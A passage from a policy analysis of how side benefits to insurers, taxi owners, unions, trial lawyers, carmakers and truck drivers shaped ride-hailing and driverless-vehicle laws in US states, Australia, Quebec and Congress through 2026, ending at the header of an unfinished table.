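Ride-hailing did not compete with insurers, but it could have left them paying for crashes that they had not priced into their premiums. Personal car policies usually contain a "livery exclusion", which removes cover when the driver carries passengers for a fee, according to NAIC (2015), the association of state insurance regulators. It was less clear who would pay when a driver had the app on and was waiting for a request. A driver in that position hit the Liu family, killing a young girl, Sophia, and severely injuring her mother and brother.

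Early state laws provided weak protection while drivers were waiting for ride requests. Colorado's 2014 law let companies provide only "contingent" cover for this period, according to NAMIC, a trade association of insurers. Contingent cover pays once the driver's own insurer has refused the claim, so an injured pedestrian could wait months for payment while the two insurers argued.

In March 2015 Uber and Lyft agreed on a model bill for states to copy, along with three insurance trade associations and the insurers Allstate, State Farm, Farmers and USAA, according to Chamness (2015), who ran one of the associations. Under the bill, while a driver waits for a request, the company or the driver must have liability cover of $50,000 for each person hurt and $100,000 for each crash. Once the driver accepts a request, the requirement rises to $1 million until the last passenger gets out. The cover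 is primary, meaning that it pays first. In return, Uber and Lyft supported insurers' right to exclude ride-hailing from personal policies altogether, according to Uber's *Introducing the TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill*.

If a driver waiting for a ride request hits three members of a family, the policy under the model bill pays them at most $100,000 in total. If the driver had accepted a request a minute earlier, it would pay up to $1 million for the same injuries. California's law narrows the gap by requiring another $200,000 of coverage while the driver waits, but the gap remains large.

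The exclusion also left gaps in drivers' own coverage. The state Ride for Hire Task Force (2017) reported that most personal auto policies in Massachusetts in 2017 did not cover any phase of ride-hailing work unless the driver bought an add-on. The companies did not insure a driver's own car against collision damage while the driver was waiting for a ride request, and only four insurers sold an add-on that did.

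Even so, people hurt by ride-hailing drivers did fairly well from this deal. Insurers wanted the companies to pay first, which was also what victims needed. Legislators who specialise in insurance adopted a version in July 2015 and extended it again in July 2026, according to NCOIL's *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2015).

### Taxi owners and a nickel a ride

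Massachusetts paid its taxi industry directly through its 2016 ride-hailing law. A committee of six legislators from both chambers agreed on the final text just before the session ended (Gallagher, 2016, *Legislature Gets Transportation Network Law On The Books*). The law charged ride-hailing companies 20 cents per trip. Cities and towns received 10 cents, the state's transport fund received 5, and the other 5, until the end of 2021, went to help taxi businesses buy new technology and train workers.

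The 5 cents per ride was probably too little to affect anyone's lobbying. Ride-hailing companies provided about 100.5 million rides in the state in 2025, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *2025 Rideshare Data Report*, so 5 cents on each would raise about $5 million. Five cents is a third of one per cent of a $15 fare. In the earlier model, an incumbent stops caring how strict the rule is only when its share of the newcomer's profit is large.

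The same Act tightened the checks on drivers by adding a state check to the companies' own screening. A company first searches commercial criminal and driving records in several states and the national sex offender register. If the driver passes, a new division of the Department of Public Utilities searches the state's own criminal, sex offender, driving and warrant records. Violent felonies and sex abuse convictions count no matter how old they are.

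In the first round of checks, which ended in April 2017, the state rejected 8,206 of about 70,800 drivers whom the companies had already approved. Reasons included violent or sexual offences, suspended licences and poor driving records. By late June, drivers had won 680 of 2,073 appeals, according to the Ride for Hire Task Force, so the state had also rejected some people it should have approved.

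The taxi money probably did not bring about the stricter check. Taxi owners had wanted more, including fingerprinting and the regular police inspections that their own cabs underwent, but the Act required neither. The inspection rule required only that cars be validly registered and inspected. Airport access probably mattered more to the timing. Uber and Lyft signed agreements in November 2016 that started the state checks about a year early. The port authority let a company collect passengers at Boston's Logan Airport only if it had signed, and pick-ups there began on 1 February 2017.

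### Levies in Australia and Quebec

Elsewhere, governments paid more and paid licence owners directly. New South Wales legalised ride-hailing in December 2015 and offered the taxi industry up to A$250 million. From February 2018 it recovered the money through a A$1 levy on both taxi and ride-hailing trips, so taxi passengers helped pay the compensation. The state's 2016 Act also gave companies that arrange trips, whether by taxi or ride-hailing car, a legal duty to protect safety, and created a commissioner to enforce it. At the same time, the state relaxed other requirements for taxis. It shifted from detailed rules about drivers to making companies responsible for safety, which could turn out stricter or looser depending on how firmly the commissioner enforces the duty.

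Quebec tightened its rules before it paid most of the compensation to taxi permit holders. In September 2017 the province told Uber that its drivers would need 35 hours of training instead of 20, police criminal record checks, and annual vehicle inspections. Uber threatened to leave but stayed. A 2019 law abolished taxi permits and put taxis and ride-hailing under the same rules. Total compensation was about C$800 million, and a levy of 90 cents a trip began in 2021. The law also stopped requiring drivers to hold a taxi-class licence, which made it easier to start driving for either service.

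Neither government appears to have weakened its rules in exchange for the taxi owners' silence. The payments addressed the owners' complaint that licences they had bought for large sums had lost most of their value, which has little bearing on how drivers should be vetted. This is roughly what the model predicts when payments come without conditions.

### Austin fights over fingerprints

In December 2015, Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks, as the city's taxi drivers did, and offered no group a side benefit. Supporters said that a name search can miss an applicant who gives a false name, while fingerprints tie the applicant to a record. The companies replied that fingerprinting slows recruitment and that the federal records it uses often show an arrest without showing whether the person was convicted. Neither side had good evidence on how many assaults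 the checks would prevent.

Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to overturn the rule. Voters rejected the measure by 56 per cent to 44 on 7 May 2016, and both companies left two days later. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting took over some of the business. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that required background checks without fingerprints and barred cities from adding their own rules. Uber and Lyft returned immediately.

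Austin's rule was the strictest of these on background checks, and it lasted little more than a year for the two largest companies. Massachusetts settled for a weaker check, which survived. The five cents per ride that Massachusetts set aside for the taxi industry probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Texas legislature could override Austin's city rule, while no higher legislature was going to override a Massachusetts state law.

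### A union gets bargaining rights, 2025

Drivers are the ride-hailing companies' own workforce, and robotaxis could later displace them. In California, most were independent contractors with no right to bargain collectively. On 29 August 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders announced support for two bills (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas announce support for legislation*, 2025). The state branch of the Service Employees International Union sponsored AB 1340, which gave more than 800,000 drivers a way to join a union and negotiate. Uber and Lyft, which had opposed AB 1340, sponsored SB 371, which cut the insurance the companies had to carry.

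The cut was to uninsured-motorist coverage, which pays the people in a ride-hailing car when another driver causes a crash and has no insurance or too little. Since 2014, California had required $1 million of this coverage while a passenger was in the car. The legislature amended SB 371 several times.

| Text of SB 371 | Uninsured-motorist cover with a passenger aboard |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1 million; the bill only clarified who could hold the policy |
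| 30 June | $50,000 per person, $100,000 per crash |
| 18 July, after two committee hearings | $100,000 per person, $300,000 per crash |
| 2 September, four days after the deal | $60,000 per person, $300,000 per crash |

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 371* (2025) shows that the bill still set cover at $100,000 per person on 20 August, nine days before the deal. The deal therefore cut cover for a badly hurt passenger by $40,000. Most of the fall from $1 million came earlier, though, and two Assembly committees had approved the July text with no votes against, so some cut would probably have passed without the deal. SEIU had little reason to ask for the lower figure and probably accepted it in exchange for AB 1340. The enacted text, in the California Legislature's *SB-371 Transportation network companies* (2025), takes effect only if AB 1340 does, so neither side could get the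 bill it wanted without the other.

Opposition to SB 371 shrank, as the model predicts. In July the state labour federation, the Teamsters, and unions for transit and transport workers all opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025). By the hearing on 9 September, the Teamsters and two transport unions were still listed as opponents but the federation was not, according to the Senate Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025).

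### Was a million dollars too much?

Uber and Lyft argued that California made them over-insure. They said mandatory insurance took 45 per cent of a typical Los Angeles fare in May 2025, and Lyft put the cost at $6 a ride, twice the national average. Those figures cover all the required insurance, not just uninsured-motorist cover. Their comparison with other carriers was stronger, because the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance confirmed that most hire-car operators in California need no uninsured-motorist cover. Passengers may also have health insurance or a car policy, and the companies already insured drivers for medical costs and lost earnings under a 2020 ballot measure.

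Opponents, including the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, answered that 17 per cent of the state's drivers have no insurance and that public health programmes, hospitals and victims would bear the losses. In a joint 2017 study, the state's insurance department and the Public Utilities Commission had found that the average uninsured-motorist claim was much larger than the average claim for death and injury under the companies' liability cover. They called uninsured-motorist cover "essential".

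The two sides also relied on different numbers. BRG, a consulting firm that used claims data from Uber and Lyft, reported that 96 per cent of Californian claims on personal car policies with a $100,000 limit settle for less than that. The Assembly Committee on Insurance concluded that about 40 per cent of ride-hailing claims would exceed the June text's limits of $50,000 and $100,000. Both figures can be true, because ride-hailing claims are larger. The companies say this is because a million-dollar policy attracts lawyers, who push up the bills. Their opponents say that low limits make claims look smaller because some losses go unpaid. Claim totals cannot show which explanation is right. That would require comparing the treatment that people with similar injuries received under high and low limits.

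BRG's data had other weaknesses. They came as quarterly totals from late 2020 to autumn 2022, when the pandemic had cut ridership and fatal crashes had risen. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance could not tell whether BRG had verified any of the data.

Before 2026, if an uninsured driver hit the car and left a passenger with $250,000 of medical bills and lost wages, the ride-hailing company's policy could have paid all of it. Now it pays $60,000, and the passenger needs another source for the remaining $190,000. A passenger who owns a car may have uninsured-motorist cover, which about 90 per cent of private policies include, and the cost then falls on ordinary drivers' premiums. A passenger from a household without a car has no such policy.

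The cut to uninsured-motorist cover probably changes the number of crashes very little. That cover applies when a driver outside the ride-hailing company is at fault, and the company has little control over how that person drives. The $1 million requirement for crashes that the company's own drivers cause did not change.

Legislators wrote that they intended the savings to benefit drivers and riders, but the Act has no mechanism to ensure this. It does require the Public Utilities Commission to publish, by 1 February 2027, average fares for the three half-years from July 2025 to the end of 2026. Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Misrepresented Its Insurance Structure To Legislature* (2026) argues that the cost figures misled legislators. The campaign group says that Uber pays about 95 per cent of its insurance money into a reserve it controls, that the reserve had reached $12.5 billion, and that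 executives earned bonuses for the passage of SB 371. Self-insurance is still a real cost, since the reserve exists to pay claims. The charge would hold if the reserve were much larger than the claims, but the group's figures do not establish that.

### Trial lawyers, June 2026

Uber then tried to limit the fees of lawyers who sue after crashes. It qualified a measure for California's November 2026 ballot that covered every car accident in the state, including those with no connection to ride-hailing. Victims would have kept at least 75 per cent of any award, and the measure would have tied recoverable medical costs to the low rates paid by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Consumer Watchdog objected that unpaid medical bills would have to come out of the lawyer's quarter, so a lawyer would earn nothing on a $1 million settlement with $250,000 of such bills. It argued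 that badly injured people would therefore struggle to find a lawyer.

The Consumer Attorneys of California funded a rival measure, supported by Consumer Watchdog, that would have expanded ride-hailing companies' liability for sexual misconduct and given them new duties to prevent it, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026). The two campaigns spent more than $50 million, much of it on television advertising, according to Politico's *Newsom signs deal to avoid Uber, attorneys ballot fight*. In June the sides agreed on a bill, SB 623, and withdrew both measures. The legislature passed the bill and Newsom signed it on 25 June, the last day for withdrawals.

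Both sides made concessions. Uber dropped the limit on lawyers' fees, according to *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery* (Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues, 2026), and the new limits on medical costs apply only to ride-hailing claims. The lawyers accepted rules on medical liens, which let a doctor treat a victim now and be paid from the eventual settlement. Investors buy some of these debts at a discount and claim the full amount. Now, if a clinic bills $80,000 and sells the debt for $20,000, the investor can recover no more than $20,000. Lawyers may no longer take payments for sending clients to such clinics.

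Uber also accepted stricter checks on drivers, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623* (2026). Companies must check a driver before activating the account and every year after that. Weapons offences and violations of protective orders within the past seven years now disqualify a driver, and some sexual and assault offences do so permanently. The committee's list includes neither fingerprinting nor the wider company liability proposed in the lawyers' ballot measure.

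One provision lets women drivers and passengers ask to be matched with each other, which the sponsors present as a safety feature. It also applies retroactively, including to pending lawsuits, so it protects the companies against existing claims that such matching is illegal discrimination. The choice may well make women safer, but applying the provision retroactively can help only the companies.

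Passengers gained on screening, but it is harder to predict what crash victims will lose. The rules on medical claims, which apply to accidents from 1 January 2027, put a new cap on what victims can owe a clinic, though some clinics may stop treating people on these terms.

### New Jersey and New York

New Jersey requires $1.5 million of uninsured-motorist cover once a driver accepts a request. In *Analysis of the Economic Effects of New Jersey Statute 39:5H-10*, Wazzan, Klenk and colleagues (2025), four BRG consultants retained by Uber and Lyft, recommend cutting it to $35,000 per person and $70,000 per crash, the state's ordinary minimum. They note that New Jersey's roads have 0.78 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, against 1.26 nationally, and that 14.1 per cent of its drivers are uninsured. Illinois, where 15.2 per cent are uninsured, requires only $50,000 of cover, and Georgia, where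 19 per cent are, requires $100,000 per person and $300,000 per crash.

These comparisons show that New Jersey is an outlier, but they do not support a cut as deep as the one proposed. Safe roads and few uninsured drivers make claims rarer, which should lower the premium for any given limit. But the right limit depends on how much a serious injury costs, and a broken spine costs as much in New Jersey as in Illinois. Wazzan and colleagues also argue that cheaper insurance would lower fares and that more ride-hailing would improve safety, usually explained by cheap rides keeping some drunk people from driving. That benefit is plausible, but it must be weighed against what uncompensated victims lose.

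In New York, the taxi drivers' main organisation did not join the campaign for lower insurance cover. Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group to which Uber gave at least $1 million, backed Governor Kathy Hochul's January 2026 proposal to narrow the injuries for which crash victims can claim extra compensation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *'CAR'-Tastrophe* (2026). A report from Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Uber and Lyft help to fund, supported the change. In 2025 New York City had already halved the cover that pays taxi and hire-car crash victims without a lawsuit, from $200,000 to $100,000. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance supported neither change, and its president called cuts in cover a "red line". Its members are often among the injured, and nobody had offered them bargaining rights in exchange for their support.

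### Four measures of passenger protection

The table compares each deal with the ride-hailing rules that it replaced. Texas is included as the case without a side benefit.

| Deal | Level | Coverage | Enforcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, 2015 | Company's cover pays first; low limits for waiting drivers | All phases of a trip, but personal insurers may exclude them | Victims no longer wait for a second insurer to refuse | Each state set its own date |
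| Massachusetts, 2016 | State check added; no fingerprints | All ride-hailing drivers | New state division | Checks a year early |
| Texas, 2017 | Austin's fingerprinting ended | One rule for every city | Moved from cities to the state | Immediate |
| California unions, 2025 | Uninsured-motorist cover down 94 per cent for one victim | Passenger aboard only, as before | No way to enforce the promised savings | From 2026; state study due by the end of 2030 |
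| California lawyers, 2026 | More disqualifying crimes; lower medical claims | Ride-hailing only | Yearly checks; wider company liability dropped | Medical limits from 2027 |

Passenger protection improved most where the interests of the group making the deal happened to match the victim's. Insurers wanted the companies to pay claims first, and trial lawyers had campaigned on sexual assault and needed to show a result. SEIU wanted bargaining rights, which are unrelated to passengers' medical bills, and passengers' insurance coverage fell. Side benefits that cost the companies little, such as the taxi nickel, seem to have had no effect on passenger protection.

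California's ride-hailing companies have kept outsiders from checking much of this against crash records. The Public Utilities Commission treated their trip data as confidential until 2021, and the public has since received one year of data, heavily redacted. SB 371 orders the commission to report how many accidents led to uninsured-motorist claims above $100,000 between 2022 and 2024, but only as an average for the whole industry, so legislators can't use the report to tell whether one company's drivers crash more often than another's.

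## What did carmakers and truck drivers win in driverless-vehicle law?

Driverless vehicles threaten two groups larger than taxi owners. Carmakers could become mere suppliers to the technology firms that own the driving software, and truck drivers could lose their jobs. General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, asked state legislatures to reserve driverless ride services for companies that already made cars. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked lawmakers to exclude heavy trucks from bills that would help driverless cars, or to require a human in the cab.

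### Michigan reserves robotaxis for carmakers, 2016

Until 2016 Michigan generally banned running cars in automatic mode on public roads except for testing, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). A package of bills that year lifted the ban and allowed driverless ride services, but only with vehicles that a "motor vehicle manufacturer" supplied or controlled. The state Senate passed its version, the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), on 7 September. To count as a manufacturer, a company had to have made and distributed vehicles in the United States that met federal safety standards, and to have registered with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

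GM qualified and was also new to the technology, having agreed in March to buy Cruise, a driverless-car developer. Google, whose driverless-car project became the company Waymo that December, had never sold a car and did not qualify.

A House committee then added a second way to qualify, and Google and Lyft supported the bills. In *Michigan's Governor Signs Historic Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2016), the law firm Dykema called this addition the one important difference between the Senate's text and the final law. The *Michigan Vehicle Code* still contained both definitions in July 2025.

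| Requirement | Established carmaker | Technology firm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles already made in or for the US | Ordinary cars that meet federal standards | Automated cars, made in the US, that meet federal standards |
| Automated miles on public roads | None | 1 million, with a test driver |
| Proof of financial cover to qualify | None | $10 million |
| State approval before carrying passengers | None | None |

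The restriction to carmakers added no test of driving software. Federal vehicle standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, so a company could meet them all without having built a system that can recognise a cyclist. The only requirement related to driving skill was the mileage test, which applied only to newcomers. A carmaker could therefore launch a service with software that had never been on a public road, while a technology firm with 900,000 test miles had to wait.

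A million miles is also too few to show much about fatal crashes. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, human drivers would cover a million miles without a death about 99 times in 100. The test does give some evidence about minor collisions, which are far more common. The threshold also suited Waymo, the newcomer that had complained, because it kept out smaller rivals. Waymo had logged more than 2.5 million test miles, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*.

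Qualifying companies had few other duties before launch. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016), a carmaker certified its own compliance, chose where its cars would run and could begin once it had notified the state. It had to fit a crash recorder, send regulators periodic incident summaries and accept liability when its driving system was at fault. The liability clause gave companies a reason to be careful. But the state could not demand more before launch, and according to the House Fiscal Agency's analysis, the bills barred towns from adding their own rules until the end of 2022.

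The legislature opened the market to Google without changing the light supervision. Protecting GM's market and supervising lightly were separate choices, and the texts do not show that legislators traded one for the other.

### General Motors takes the bill to other states

In early 2017 legislators introduced similar bills, without the second way to qualify, in at least Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee. Lowy (2017) reported in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* that GM denied being behind the bills, but that legislators in four states said its lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such legislation. As of April, only Michigan had enacted such a bill, according to *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017), a critique by four antitrust lawyers.

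GM argued that public trust was at stake. Its lobbyist Harry Lightsey said that one unsafe vehicle on the road "could have very harmful repercussions" for the technology. That is a good reason to test vehicles before they carry passengers, but a poor reason to consider whether the company has sold cars before. Lange and colleagues pointed to California's records for 2016, in which technology firms had driven hundreds of thousands more automated miles than carmakers, and the technology firms' test drivers had taken over less often. The takeover comparison is weak because companies counted takeovers in their own ways and drove on different roads. But the difference in miles is enough to show that making cars was a bad proxy for experience with driverless ones.

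Some versions of the bill also required automatic crash notification, with specifications that Lange and colleagues thought resembled GM's own OnStar system. This requirement may have served passengers as well as GM, since a car with no driver has nobody to call an ambulance if the passenger is unconscious. A specification that favored no company would have given passengers the same protection.

Carmakers disagreed about GM's bills. Ford and Volvo joined Waymo, Uber and Lyft in a coalition against them, and Volkswagen worried that they would shut out partly automated cars. A Colorado legislator refused GM's request because she did not want to "pick winners and losers". In Arizona, according to the chairman of the state Senate's transport committee, every other company at a meeting with the governor's staff opposed the proposal. GM was asking for protection from other carmakers as well as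 from technology firms, so it lost the industry allies it would usually have had.

### Congress leaves out heavy trucks, 2017

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. A month later a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act. Both bills would have required companies to report to NHTSA on how they had addressed safety and cybersecurity, but NHTSA could not have made them wait for its approval.

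Both bills would also have raised the limit on exemptions from federal vehicle standards. These standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet some of them. NHTSA may exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer if they are as safe overall as ordinary ones. The House bill would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000.

The third main provision, preemption, would have left licensing, insurance and traffic law to the states but barred them from setting their own rules for the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. The bills would have blocked rules like one proposed in New Jersey in 2026, which would require cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor.

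None of this applied to vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters had lobbied to keep trucks out, while the American Trucking Associations, which represents haulage firms, wanted them in. The union probably deserves less credit for the exclusion in the House than in the Senate. In the House, one committee oversees vehicle design and another oversees commercial trucking (Holland & Knight, 2026), so the committee that wrote the SELF DRIVE Act had a procedural reason to avoid trucks. The Senate Commerce Committee handles both subjects, and it chose to leave trucks out after holding a hearing on them.

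The exclusion removed truck drivers' strongest objection, but other groups still objected to the bill. Safety organisations thought the reports too weak and opposed preemption. Trial lawyers wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration instead of court. Several Democratic senators held up the AV START Act on these grounds, and quick passage became harder after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An attempt to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation failed that December. The concession to truck drivers could not replace those that safety-minded senators wanted, as predicted for a bill that needs the support of more than one hesitant group.

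Supporters of the technology regard the bills' failure as deadly. In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer link it to the 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though they accept that opponents of the bills did not cause them all. The bills would probably have saved few of those lives, because the main obstacle in those years was the software. Waymo did not need the exemptions, since it put its system in ordinary cars that already met federal standards, yet it opened a fully driverless service to the public only in 2020.

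### California's truck ban, 2023 to 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licensed driverless cars but barred automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, even for testing. The Teamsters already had the protection they wanted, but only while the DMV kept that rule. The union sponsored a bill to take the decision away from the department by requiring a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks for at least five years. Legislators passed it in 2023 by 105 votes to six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling the existing rules sufficient.

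Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, in September 2024. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he said that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He also said that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's backers had not accepted.

The vetoes did not put any trucks on the road, because the DMV's ban remained in force until the department lifted it on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new rules, and the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) analyses them.

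| Measure | DMV ban, until April 2026 | AB 2286, vetoed in 2024 | DMV rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | No automated heavy trucks | A human operator in every truck | A human aboard for 500,000 test miles, then 500,000 without, plus a safety case |
| Coverage | All vehicles over 10,000 pounds | The same | Freight trucks allowed; most large passenger vehicles still barred |
| Enforcement | DMV issued no permits | Simple to check by looking in the cab | DMV can restrict fleet size, place, speed and weather, or revoke permits |
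| Timing | No end date | State report on safety and jobs due in 2030 or later | Operator can leave when the miles are complete |

A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. In California, it must cover at least 14 areas, and DMV staff assess each one. Trucks need a million test miles, ten times as many as cars. Only 200,000 of those must be driven in California, so a company that has already tested in Texas can count its miles there toward the rest. Ten trucks, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could complete the California portion in under five months, whereas the 2023 bill would have kept a human aboard for at least five years.

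In August 2026 the Teamsters sued to have the truck rules repealed. According to Teamsters (2026), the DMV used a shortened procedure meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits, and assumed that automated trucks would not eliminate any jobs. That assumption is hard to believe over a long period, although it might hold for a first year of testing with operators aboard. The DMV issued its first truck permits, to the developers Aurora and Kodiak, within days of the lawsuit (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Xavier Becerra, then running for governor, promised to reverse the rules if he won.

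The union may have made a mistake by rejecting Newsom's amendments. It had overwhelming support in the legislature and a ban in its favour, which usually puts an incumbent in a strong position. But the legislature had given control of driverless safety to the DMV, whose director Newsom had appointed, so the ban depended on his support. Nineteen months after the second veto, the union had neither the ban nor an agreement.

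### Does a person in the cab prevent crashes?

An operator could take over when the software fails and do things that software can't, such as securing a load that has shifted. But taking over is hard because most people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works. Federal investigators found that the safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been looking at her phone.

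The crash evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from cars. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin that June with an employee in the front seat of each car, and still reported several crashes to NHTSA within months. A company can therefore achieve a good safety record without an employee on board, and having one doesn't guarantee a good record. But Waymo and Tesla use different software and drive different routes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the employee affected safety.

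Driverless trucks have too short a record to show whether they kill more often than the average vehicle. They would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they do not. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with an empty driver's seat only in spring 2025. It soon put an observer back in the seat because PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, asked for one. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety.

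California's rules could produce better evidence on whether an operator makes a difference to safety. Each company has to drive half a million miles with an operator and then the same distance without one, and must report collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles travelled. Comparing the two phases would show the operator's effect if the roads and software stayed much the same. Each phase is too short to measure deaths but may be long enough to reveal a large change in minor crashes.

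The Teamsters have a sound reason for wanting more caution with trucks than with cars. A truck that weighs 16 times as much as a car and moves twice as fast carries 64 times the energy. That supports longer tests and tighter limits on where trucks can go. It supports requiring an operator only if the operator can react in time, and the union's announcement of its lawsuit includes no crash figures to show this. An operator looks like a sensible precaution early in testing, but there is little evidence for requiring one for a fixed number of years regardless of the truck's record.

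### Did leaving trucks out keep them under stricter rules?

Neither 2017 bill became law, so the exclusion of trucks did not itself change any rule. Had the bills passed, its effect would have varied by state.

In California, excluding trucks from the federal bills would have left them under the state's ban and given truck makers no new federal law with which to challenge it. The ban was much stricter than the rules the bills offered. Texas had no strict rules to preserve, because a 2017 state law allowed vehicles to operate with nobody inside. Excluding trucks there would have lost the federal safety reports without keeping any stronger protection, though the loss would have been small because NHTSA could not hold up a vehicle while reading them. In both states, the exclusion would also have denied trucks the larger exemptions from vehicle standards, which counts in its favour.

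Older federal trucking rules stayed in force, but they protected the public from driverless trucks only incidentally. One requires a driver to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, behind a truck that has stopped on the highway. The rule prevents rear-end collisions, but it is hard to follow without a person aboard. Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in 2024 because they wanted more evidence that the lights worked as well as the devices, and later granted Aurora a temporary waiver. A standard written for driverless trucks could have specified whether such lights were acceptable.

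California's ban also had a drawback. While it lasted, a state with some of the most demanding regulators gathered no test data on heavy trucks, and companies built up their records in places with looser requirements.

### Congress tries again, 2026

A new SELF DRIVE Act reached the House in February 2026. It would require companies to prepare a safety case and report crashes to a national database, according to BillSponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). These requirements go further than the reports of 2017. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), unions resisted the bill, which would also preempt state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels.

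The sponsors of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* offered drivers no visible benefit. Neither the original bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) nor its replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on workers. The bill advanced on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), although she still expected Congress to agree on a law. Some members thought the bill overrode too much state authority, and some thought it required too little data from companies. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had told the subcommittee in January that parts of the wider package of vehicle bills were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" (Brooks, 2026).

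Congress is again handling trucks separately, but this time there is a proposal specifically for them. In June, Holland & Knight described a planned federal framework for driverless commercial trucks that cross state lines. The House Transportation Committee is responsible for that framework, and its leaders had introduced a $580 billion highway bill in May, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). The committee that oversees vehicle design would still control the standards for the trucks. Congress could therefore settle how companies may operate driverless trucks without settling how they must build them, or the reverse.

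Congress had still passed no law on driverless vehicles by July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. That month Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, announced a narrower bill after stalled Waymo cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco. It would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency services and let officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Waymo said it supported common rules for working with emergency crews. In late October the Department of Transportation was still working on its own update to the federal rules for automated trucks, according to Garner-Bunch's *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (2026).

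## What happened when robotaxi bills offered benefits to drivers?

The sponsors of the 2026 federal bill on driverless vehicles offered drivers nothing, but two other legislatures considered offering them more that year. In Washington, D.C., a robotaxi bill that included bargaining rights for ride-hailing drivers died in committee. A California bill would have required robotaxi companies to employ hundreds of people to assist their cars remotely, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

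### Retraining money, May 2026

The District of Columbia allows companies to test driverless cars only with an operator inside. Its transport department has spent years developing a permit for testing without one, and Councilmember Charles Allen wrote in May that progress had stalled. He and two colleagues then introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), which set out a route from testing to paid rides.

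A company would have to test in the District for at least 180 days and 250,000 miles before applying. It would need $5 million of liability cover for each car, a plan for dealing with police and fire crews, and another for power cuts and network failures. The department could refuse a company whose cars posed a greater risk of injury or death than a human driver of average competence. This standard was much more demanding than Michigan's, which let carmakers certify themselves.

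The bill already had a side benefit for drivers. Companies would pay $1 million to apply, $5 million for a three-year permit and 15 cents for every mile their cars drove. Half of the money left after the programme's costs would go to public transport, and the other half to training for ride-hailing drivers who had lost work to robotaxis or might lose it.

Despite the money offered to drivers, unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups opposed the bill at a hearing on 13 July, citing safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). The machinists' union, IAM Union (2026), which represents tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers across North America, complained of a "lack of guardrails" to protect drivers and the local economy. Robotaxi companies and business groups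 mostly supported the bill but disliked the fleet cap, the mileage charge and a ban on paid rides before 2028. The cyclists' association WABA (2026), which had no fare income at stake, praised the bill's cautious approach.

### What changed by November

Allen said at the hearing that the council would spend the summer refining the bill with the groups involved. The table compares the May text with the 9 November revision, as Rogers describes it.

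| Provision | May bill | November revision | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
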